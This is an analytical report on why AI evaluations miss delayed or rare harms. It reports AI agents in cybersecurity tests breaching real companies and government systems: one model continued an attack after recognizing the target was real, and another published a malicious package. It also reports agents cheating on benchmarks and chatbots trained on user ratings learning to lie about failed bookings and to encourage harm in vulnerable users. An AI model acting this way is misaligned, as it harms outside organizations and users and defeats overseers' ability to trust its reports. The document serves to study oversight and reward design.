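The Hugging Face attack also led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three breaches, the earliest from April. On July 27, it notified the affected organizations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments the models had used.

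The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent tries to break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompt told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the agent took and used. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned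 about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic already had the transcripts it needed to find these breaches, and it acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. But occasional spot checks would probably have missed all six runs. Reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have given about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one of the six, and reaching an even chance would have taken about 15,400. The review was quick because it looked for signs that Claude had reached the internet, and OpenAI's disclosure had given Anthropic a reason to look for them.

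Breaches were much more frequent in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AAP reported that AISI ran a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, some of them directed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI says the institute ran these tests with internet access. At a rate of 10 in 122 runs, a reviewer who read ten transcripts at random would more likely than not have found a problem.

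### Warnings that staff saw

The evaluators in the Hugging Face case had some warning. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a difficult cybersecurity evaluation. It learned of the breach a week after it happened, and its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to Fortune (2026). Yet a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month before that, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. At that point the staff could see the behaviour but did not recognize where it was leading, so more monitoring would not necessarily have helped.

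In another case, AI agents wrote to a public website that almost nobody looked at. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their report on September 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and it had not disclosed this. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour when it appears in training or evaluation.

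### How long the effects stayed unknown

| Case | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Days until the developer knew | When the developer reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest of the three breaches | April | July 24 | 85 to 114 | July 27, to the affected organizations |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | 54 | September 10, to Services Australia |
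| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | A week later | About 7 | July 21, to the public |
| OpenAI, New South Wales government | Week before October 6 | Within 48 hours | 2 at most | Within 48 hours, to the state government |

The first row has a range because Anthropic gives only the month. In the Medicare case, discovery took 54 days and notice took another 30, so Services Australia spent 84 days unaware that an outsider had been in its system.

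The New South Wales case suggests that developers can shorten these delays. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they aren't meant to. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to warn the state government so quickly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI was also introducing real-time monitoring, along with tighter limits on when agents can reach the internet. Such an alarm works only if someone has specified which interactions are improper and staff take it more seriously than they took the June 27 alert.

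We can't estimate a typical delay from the table because it includes only effects that somebody found. An effect from last winter that nobody has found yet would have a longer delay than any of these. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By the hearing, it had told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. It was also spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records, more than any team of people could read. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

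### Why the score could not reflect the harm

The score in a capture-the-flag exercise depends on whether the agent finds the flag. A run in which the agent breaks into an unrelated company therefore gets the same score as one that stays inside the practice network, if both succeed or both fail. In the terms of the two-patch example, the break-in lowers U and leaves B unchanged. Anthropic's scores may still have been accurate measures of hacking skill, which is what the tests were for. They would mislead only someone who took a good score to mean that the run had gone well.

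The same gap can arise when a grader scores a research question by comparing the agent's figure with a known answer. A correct figure taken from a non-public file scores the same as one from a published table, and an agent that reports it could not find the figure would score worse than either. This grader would reward a breach whenever a breach was the easiest way to the answer, so an agent could learn to breach systems without any interest in hacking.

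The Hugging Face agents seem to have learned to cheat during training. OpenAI found that they had tried to cheat on ExploitGym by looking up solutions online, and ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the cheating got worse because it had worked in earlier training runs. Training had already reinforced the behaviour by the time OpenAI understood it, which is one of the harms of late discovery.

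Developers could subtract points from an agent's score for any contact with an outside system. Anthropic and Irregular would have had no reason to add such a penalty, since both believed that contact was impossible. The penalty also wouldn't measure how much harm a contact did, because that depends on facts held by the system's owner. OpenAI had this problem when it reviewed the Australian incidents, in which its agents queried a reporting system of the Victorian Agency for Health Information and retrieved configuration details and summary statistics. OpenAI had records of what the agents did but said it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible, because this depended on the agency's access policies.

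### What the agents knew about their targets

At the start of Anthropic's tests, the agents and evaluators shared a false belief because the evaluators had written it into the prompt. The agents then came across evidence against it, and their written reasoning shows how each model responded.

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the company it was attacking was real, and it continued the attack. Anthropic explains that the model assumed the company was part of the exercise, but Anthropic reports that reasoning in only two of the runs.

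Before publishing the package, Mythos 5 wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognize the genuine organizations vouching for the security of its connections, and partly because the systems' date was in 2026. It never reconsidered, and when real scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

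The unreleased research model also treated its targets as simulated for most of the run. It then noticed that the system it had broken into was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic sees these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic has an interest in the operational explanation, though it has been arranging for METR to review the transcripts independently. The models' reasoning partly supports that explanation, since Mythos 5 recognized that the action would be wrong if the target was real, and its mistake was about the facts. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model got the facts right and continued.

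The Medicare agent had much less reason to be confused. Its task called for real published statistics, so nothing in the assignment suggested the portal was a simulation. The important question for this agent is whether it understood that it lacked permission. Its failed attempt at another agency suggests it had already run into access controls that day, but an agent can treat a refusal as a technical obstacle without understanding it as a rule. OpenAI's statement that its "models took actions we did not intend" describes the company's intentions, not what the agent understood.

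According to ITPro, some agents in the Hugging Face incident refused to take part because they considered it unethical to target the company. Those agents seem to have treated Hugging Face as a real organization they could harm. Their refusals make it harder to argue that the other agents could not have known this, though agents in different runs may have seen different evidence.

Investigators could reconstruct this much partly because the models write out their reasoning as they work, in a record called the chain of thought. The studies of insecure code found that this record is incomplete, and it may be getting less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's evaluations of its newer model Astra found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about potential misbehaviour. A reviewer of Astra's transcripts could still find an unauthorized connection, but would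 have a harder time telling whether the model had mistaken a real company for a simulated one.

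## Advice that pleases now and costs later

Services Australia had no say in how OpenAI scored the agent that broke into its website, but people who ask a chatbot for personal advice rate the answer themselves. They will live with the consequences, so they have good reason to care about them. However, they normally rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have acted on it. Their rating can therefore reflect only the benefit they expect, and the answer itself helps shape that expectation.

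Suppose a woman who has quarrelled with her brother asks a chatbot whether to send him an angry letter. A reconciliation is worth 10 to her, and a lasting break is worth −10. The letter has a 30 percent chance of bringing a reconciliation, so it is worth −4 on average. A phone call has a 60 percent chance, so it is worth 2 on average. If the chatbot recommends the call and gives honest odds, she rates the answer at 2. If it praises the letter until she believes the letter has an 80 percent chance of bringing a reconciliation, she rates the answer at 6.

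In the two-patch example, the evaluator overlooked the break-in before the agent submitted anything. Here the agent's answer creates the evaluator's error, so the agent can earn more reward by making the error larger. It can do this without knowing anything about the brother, as long as it has learned which kinds of answer make people confident. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them excessively *sycophancy*.

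### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

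OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover things like whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

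Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed datasets. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

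The trial with users was unlikely to expose the problem. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was checking a model trained on users' immediate reactions against more of those reactions. In the earlier notation, the trial could confirm that B had risen but revealed little about U. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the withdrawal, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

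OpenAI could react within days because flattery is visible in the answers. The episode shows that training on user reactions can produce behaviour the developer rejects, but we cannot tell from it how much harm that behaviour caused, because OpenAI did not report what users did after following the advice.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effect of thumbs ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models as the users. In each round, the model talked to these users and received thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained it on the results. It behaved almost entirely well at first but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

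In one setting, a user asked the agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the agent mentioned the error. After training, the agent claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the agent learned to leave out the risks. These simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and then gave higher ratings, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

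Their most worrying result came from conversations that resembled therapy. Only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded the agent for encouraging behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The agent learned to tell the two groups apart and encouraged such behaviour only in the 2 percent. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Someone who read a few conversations at random could easily miss the pattern, as with the breaches in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

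Two remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Adding ordinary safety data to the training had little effect, even when it made up 75 percent of the total. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking claims, but the agent began talking users out of booking. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's dishonest garage similarly switches to another form of cheating when the owner asks for the old parts.

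The users were all simulated, and the training covered conversations of only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and didn't produce much more harm. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones and that the agent can recognize them. Recognizing them was fairly easy here because the users' descriptions hinted at their character.

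Later evidence supports parts of this account. *RLHS* reports that in simulated shopping, users' satisfaction rose while their actual benefit fell. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a similar satisfaction signal to a real product, though as one reward among several.

### Conversations that users rated and later regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. To protect privacy, a small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. It judged whether each conversation could leave the user with false beliefs or lead them to hand over their moral judgments, or their personal decisions and actions, to the AI. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript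 rarely shows what the user did next.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. These rates are rough. The automatic ratings fell within one level of a human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

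In a second analysis, Sharma and colleagues used 563,612 user-rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8 percent of them a thumbs up. The table compares the risky conversations with that average.

| What the AI could distort | Ratings of all conversations with moderate or severe potential | Ratings where the transcript suggests the harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
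| Moral judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The harmful actions were often messages that Claude had drafted or coached and that users sent to partners, former partners or relatives. Some users came back with comments such as "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". The low ratings in these cases are partly a result of the method, because the classifier often identified the cases by the user's regret. The study therefore can't show how many people who follow such advice come to regret it.

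Sharma and colleagues probably undercount regret as well, because they examined each conversation separately. If someone sent a message, lost a friend and never reopened the chat, their regret would not appear in the data. The researchers found signs of harmful actions in 0.018 percent of the December conversations and of adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent, and they treat both figures as likely lower bounds.

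The false beliefs are the more serious problem for training on ratings. Users in the rated sample who had adopted them still gave above-average ratings. In the December conversations, some such users had ended relationships, lost money or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret. This harm belongs to the "unrecognized" category in the five-way division above. Waiting for these users to see the results doesn't help, because they interpret the results through the belief that the AI confirmed.

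High ratings alone don't prove that people like the harmful part of a conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who leave thumbs ratings may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, sampled up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model choose the best. Its choices barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This is less alarming than the thumbs data, but the preference model also offered little protection against such answers.

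The label "disempowering" also covers some harmless answers. In one example, a hungry, overwhelmed user with a report due asked the AI to decide what to do next. Both answers told the user to eat and then return to the report. The preference model scored the answer that gave orders, which was labeled disempowering, at 0.84, and the one that left the decision to the user at −0.14. Many people in that position would reasonably prefer the orders.

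### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Transcripts can't show whether flattery changes people or whether people who are already sure of themselves seek it out, but experiments that randomly assign participants to a chatbot can. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two such experiments. In the first, 804 people read about an invented conflict in which most outsiders had judged one person to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's answer that either sided with that person or agreed with the outsiders, and answered questions from that person's point of view. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot.

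| Effect of the flattering AI, on scales from 1 to 7 | Invented conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (62%) | +1.03 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 (9%) | +0.46 (9%) |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The answers that made people less willing to make amends also got better ratings. The flattering chatbot in the second experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be at fault, the models on average said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

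The experiments measured intentions soon after the conversation and did not track whether anyone later apologized. In the second experiment, nobody knew who was in the wrong, so some participants who felt more justified afterward may have been right. The researchers also compared two chatbots with each other, so the results don't show what people would have thought without advice.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study with a sample that matched the US census. Flattering AI consistently made people feel good in the moment, but it didn't increase their intellectual humility or their connection to the people in their lives the way support from other people typically does. The paper argues that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard people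 hold their friends and partners to.

Other trials found no effect on average. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites a four-week randomized study by Fang and colleagues, in which the type of chatbot use assigned to participants made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may use chatbots more. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials from 2025, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being, though Luettgau and colleagues also found that people readily follow an AI's personal advice.

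These null results are evidence against the idea that ordinary chatbot use does large, widespread harm within weeks. They also suggest that popular advice often does its users little lasting good. They provide almost no evidence about rare harms. If one user in 1,000 came to serious harm, a trial with 1,000 people would include one such case on average, too few to distinguish from chance.

### Do users punish bad advice by leaving?

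A developer could answer that ratings are only users' first judgment of the advice. People who get bad advice stop coming back, so a company that tracks how many users return will notice the problem and fix it.

This works for harm that comes quickly and has an obvious cause. A traveller whose booking never existed finds out by the time they reach the airport. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed its flattery, some of them after discovering that their confidence in their own work rested on it. Others welcomed it, and some valued the chatbot as accessible therapy.

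Evaluators can miss harm that appears slowly. If a chatbot encourages someone to leave a secure job and the harm becomes clear two years later, the person may have had hundreds of pleasant conversations with it by then. The developer will probably have replaced the model, so no one can correct the one that gave the advice. Even when a user regrets the advice within the same conversation, the feedback is hard to use, because training has to connect a late thumbs-down with advice given perhaps 50 messages earlier. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, describe this as a credit-assignment problem, in which training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

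Retention rates can fail to reveal rare harm even if every harmed user leaves immediately. Suppose 80 percent of users return each month to a candid chatbot. A flattering chatbot raises this to 82 percent among users it doesn't harm, but it seriously harms one user in 100, who never returns. Overall, about 81 percent return, so the flattering chatbot still looks better. It would look worse only if it harmed more than about 2.4 percent of users. The severity of the harm doesn't affect this calculation, because each user who leaves counts as one departure, whether they lost an evening or their savings.

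Users don't leave a chatbot over harm they never trace to it. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologize and then loses a friend may blame the friend. If the chatbot also makes other people seem less understanding by comparison, the harm gives the user another reason to return. The three-week study offers some support for this, although it didn't show that users who drifted from their friends used the chatbot more. Good advice can reduce use, because a person who settles a quarrel no longer needs to discuss it. Anderson and colleagues note that user retention targets reward continued use even when less use would be better for the user.

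They propose that developers offer an optional mode trained on later outcomes, such as whether users have fewer regrets and make progress towards their own goals. Asking users about regret a month later would identify those who wished they hadn't sent a message. But most of the users who acted on false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study would probably say they regretted nothing.

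## Waiting for the outcome or using an early sign of it

A simple remedy is to judge an action after its results are known, as when users are asked about regret a month later. This is called *hindsight feedback*. In the two-patch example, the company could wait a year before rating each patch. The one fast patch in ten that leads to a break-in would then lower the average rating for fast patches to 4, compared with 7 for slow ones. Over enough patches, training would favour the slow patch without anyone having to foresee a break-in.

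The difficulty is following enough patches. If the company follows ten fast patches for a year, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them leads to a break-in, and fast patches will then look better in its records.

### What waiting costs

Rare harms take many cases to find. If an action does harm once in 1,000 times, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent when *n* reaches 2,995. An evaluator therefore has to follow about 3,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the harm at least once, or about 30,000 if the harm happens once in 10,000 times. The evaluator also has to wait for the outcome of each case. A company that merges ten patches a day would need 300 days to collect 3,000 of them and another year to learn how the last one turned out.

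A single case of harm is also weak evidence that the action caused it if the harm sometimes happens without the action. Suppose one payment system in 1,000 suffers a break-in without the action, and the action doubles that rate. An evaluator would need about 23,500 systems in each group, with and without the action, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

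When harm does appear, someone has to trace it to one action among many. Suppose an agent submitted 200 patches in the year of a break-in, and the company can't tell which one let the intruder in. If it divides the loss of 50 equally, each patch's rating drops by 0.25. A fast patch has a 10 percent chance of causing that loss, so it lowers its own rating by an expected 0.025, far less than its lead of 2.

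Finally, learning from outcomes means letting the harm happen. An evaluator who follows 3,000 cases that each carry a one-in-1,000 risk of harm will on average watch three people or companies suffer it. That may be acceptable when the harm is an hour of lost service, but nobody can take back leaked medical records. Evaluators also never learn of some outcomes. OpenAI learned of its agent's breach of the Medicare portal 54 days later, and only because another incident had prompted a search.

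### Whether people notice failures eventually

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) discusses work such as business strategy, whose results may be measurable only in the long term. Carlsmith warned that training on such distant rewards can be slow, because each round has to wait for the one before, and that there may be few data points to train on. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that he thinks waiting works for most tasks.

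Byrnes answered that hard-to-evaluate work is more of an edge case. His example was bridge design, where failure is far in the future and catastrophic. In most other work, he argued, people find out when something is wrong. A company with a bad head of marketing notices that it has no new customers, and code that cheats on its tests doesn't work, so somebody complains.

He also denied that an agent needs training on long tasks to pursue a distant reward, since people went to the moon without practising on earlier moon landings. In his example, the owner of an AI gives it $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if it turns the money into a billion dollars. After withdrawing the billion, the owner waits a year before pressing the button. During that year, lawyers, accountants, the police or a public outcry can expose any wrongdoing.

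Carlsmith summed up this view as the claim that people can evaluate almost everything by waiting for it to fail. He added that this can't work for the most important failure, an AI takeover, because nobody could give the AI a negative reward afterward. Byrnes accepts this limit and says only that his method would make a lot of money until then.

The method has trouble with much smaller failures too. The insecure LocalAI code works, so its ordinary users would never complain. The year of checking would reveal the missing input check in the two-patch example about one time in ten. The method also gives the agent a reason to hide problems until the year is over. Byrnes assumes that the AI can't yet manipulate its owner or steal the button, but hiding a flaw from an accountant takes less skill than either.

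Byrnes's argument about motivation is more persuasive. If an agent expects a review and cares about the result, that can affect its choices before the review happens. An evaluator could then discourage many bad actions with a few reviews.

### Raising the penalty when detection is unlikely

This is an old idea in the theory of criminal punishment. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that a punishment has to be heavier when it is less certain. Becker put the argument in economic terms in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Let *p* be the probability of conviction and *f* the punishment. If offenders care only about the average result, deterrence depends on the product *p* × *f*. The state can halve *p*, double *f* and deter the same number of crimes while spending less on police. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that the state should combine a probability of conviction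 close to zero with an enormous punishment.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* considers an evaluator who wants an AI to write an original essay based on the books in a library, but who can't read the whole library. Saunders proposes that the evaluator compare the essay with a few books chosen at random and, if this reveals plagiarism, subtract an amount inversely proportional to the chance of catching it. Suppose the AI copied from one book in 10,000 and the evaluator checks ten. The chance of detection is 0.1 percent, so if copying gains the AI 2 points, a penalty above 2,000 makes copying lose points on average. The evaluator therefore needs to be able to recognize plagiarism only some of the time.

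In the two-patch example, suppose that 10 percent of fast patches lead to a break-in within the year and that the company traces one break-in in five back to the patch. The review catches 2 percent of fast patches. The fast patch scores 2 points higher in the first rating, so the penalty has to exceed 2 / 0.02 = 100 for the slow patch to earn the higher average reward. The penalty would have to be 250 to bring the fast patch's average reward down to its true value of 4. That is five times the actual damage, because the company traces only a fifth of the cases.

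The table shows what happens when the review catches less. The last column assumes the review also wrongly flags one patch in 10,000.

| Chance that the review catches a fast patch | Penalty needed | Fast patches submitted before a penalty is 95% likely | Average reward of a slow patch with mistaken blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 149 | 6.99 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2,995 | 6.8 |
| 0.001% | 200,000 | About 300,000 | −13 |

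In the bottom row, an agent that learns by trial and error will probably submit many thousands of fast patches, each with a reward of 9, before it receives its first penalty, and by then training will have established the habit. An agent that understands the rule could avoid the fast patch from the start, as Saunders assumes, but it would have to believe in a penalty it has never seen.

Fast and slow patches are equally likely to be blamed by mistake, so mistaken blame doesn't change which is better. But the penalty is now so large that a slow patch earns −13 on average, so the agent would do better to submit nothing. If the review mistakenly blamed slow patches more often than it caught fast ones, the ranking would also be wrong, and a larger penalty would make the error worse.

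Saunders describes a similar kind of excessive caution. An agent that is unsure whether it might plagiarize by accident will avoid writing about Shakespeare, because so many books could turn out to resemble its essay, and will write about an obscure blog post instead. It will also prefer the kinds of violation that are hardest for the evaluator to detect.

The evaluator also has to know the chance of detection. If the company believes it catches 2 percent of cases but really catches 1 percent, a penalty of 110 lowers the fast patch's average reward by only 1.1, and the fast patch still has the higher average. The company can't work out the rate from the cases it caught, because it doesn't know how many it missed. Saunders suggests using a lower bound on the probability, which keeps the deterrent but makes the penalties even larger. The company could also plant known flaws and count how many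 the review finds, though this measures detection only for the kinds of flaw it plants.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, list reasons why states don't rely on huge fines with a tiny chance of detection. Offenders go bankrupt before they can pay, courts sometimes convict innocent people, and the public considers extreme punishments unfair. An AI agent can't go bankrupt, and standard training aims at the average reward, so AI agents fit Becker's assumptions better than human offenders do. The risk of punishing the innocent remains the same for AI agents. When the chance of detection is zero, as with the SHA-256 strings that only their maker can judge, no penalty has any effect.

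### Replaying the future in a game

Developers can avoid most of these drawbacks if they can copy the agent's world and run it forward. Liu, Che and colleagues did this in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players found cities, research technologies and fight over hundreds of turns. The game shows a running score, but an investment that helps a player later can lower it at first.

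The system saves a game partway through and plays it to the end eight times, with the game's built-in computer players making the moves. It uses the average final score as the value of the saved position. The system can trace results to causes because it can start from the same position, try two different decisions and compare what follows, which a company can't do with a reorganization.

Liu and colleagues first used the replays to check how well the current score predicts the outcome. They took pairs of positions whose replays gave clearly different results and counted how often the position with the higher current score did worse in the end. This happened in 26 percent of pairs in Freeciv, and the rate across eight strategy games ranged from 8 percent in backgammon to 68 percent in Othello. In Freeciv, the rate was 55 percent for pairs from the first tenth of the game and 8 percent for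 pairs from the last tenth. It was still about a fifth up to turn 69 when both positions came from the same starting map, so luck with the map doesn't explain the result.

Liu and colleagues then asked five OpenAI models which of two positions would do better. On pairs where the scoreboard was misleading, the models were right 26 to 34 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Warning them in the prompt that visible scores can mislead raised this to only 32 to 38 percent. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, which they call the judge, on 10,800 pairs labelled with replayed results, and it was right on 77.5 percent. Its advantage came from the labels, since the same small model trained on the preferences of GPT-5.6 Sol was right on only 39 percent, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's own 33 percent.

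Finally, they trained an agent to play, using the judge's predictions as the reward. Training had four stages, starting near the end of the game and moving back to the beginning. The table shows the average number of points the agent gained in the last two stages and its average final score in full games after training.

| Reward | Gain when training on the last 80 turns | Gain when training on the full 120 turns | Final score in full games |
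|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 |
| Current scoreboard | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 |
| Judge | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 |
| Scoreboard early in the game, judge later | Not tested | 5.21 | 22.37 |
| Final score early in the game, judge later | Not tested | 5.15 | 23.35 |

The judge helped most in the middle of the game, where the scoreboard is often misleading and was nearly useless as a reward. In turns 10 to 29, the judge's predictions were almost unrelated to the final result, so Liu and colleagues combined it with a simpler reward for the opening. The combined rewards produced the largest gains over the full game, but the final scores were close. The best combination finished at 23.35, compared with 23.21 and 23.29 for the two simplest rewards. The combinations gained more partly because they started from an agent trained on the judge, and that agent was weaker at full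 games than the one trained on final scores. Replayed outcomes clearly improved the judge, but it is less clear that they improved the agent's play.

Replay also saved a lot of time. The training ran 48 rounds in sequence, and each round needed finished games. If real outcomes had taken a year to arrive in each round, the training would have taken 48 years.

A payments company could run a copy of its software through a simulated year of ordinary traffic and find that a log file fills the disk in month four. But it can't copy the people who might attack the software or the regulator who might object to it. The game Freeciv has complete rules, so a replay leaves out only the skill of other players. Even in Freeciv, the judge's accuracy on misleading pairs fell from 77.5 to 59 percent when Liu and colleagues changed the rules.

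### Early signs and when they are valid

The Freeciv judge predicts a distant outcome from something available now. Medical researchers have long done the same, for example by measuring the size of a tumour instead of waiting to see how long cancer patients live. An early measurement used in place of a later outcome is called a *surrogate*.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard criterion for a surrogate in 1989. According to *Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (2016), it requires that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) states the condition formally: once the surrogate S is known, knowing the treatment T must add no information about the outcome Y (T ⊥ Y | S). If tumour size meets this condition, patients with tumours of the same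 size have the same prospects, whichever drug they took. The condition describes a whole population, so a surrogate can satisfy it and still mislead about individuals.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements because a single one rarely captures everything a treatment does. They first use old records, in which the long-term outcome is already known, to build a rule that predicts that outcome from the early measurements. They then apply the same rule to the people in a new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

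Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of follow-up. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The standard errors were also 35 percent smaller, because the index leaves out chance events in later years that are unrelated to the training.

Suppose the payments company uses error reports in a patch's first month as its surrogate. In its old records, patches with no error reports cost 1 on average over the year, and patches with reports cost 6. Now it randomly assigns tasks to an agent or to its own programmers. In the first month, 90 percent of the agent's patches have no error reports, compared with 70 percent of the programmers'. The predicted cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 for the agent and 2.5 for the programmers, so after one month the agent looks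 better by 1.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind such an estimate. The first is that the new experiment compares like with like, which random assignment ensures. The second is that Prentice's condition holds after accounting for background facts about each case. The third, *comparability*, is that the early signs predict the outcome in the new cases as they did in the old ones. The company can check the first assumption after a month, but it can't check the other two for the agent's patches without waiting for the outcome.

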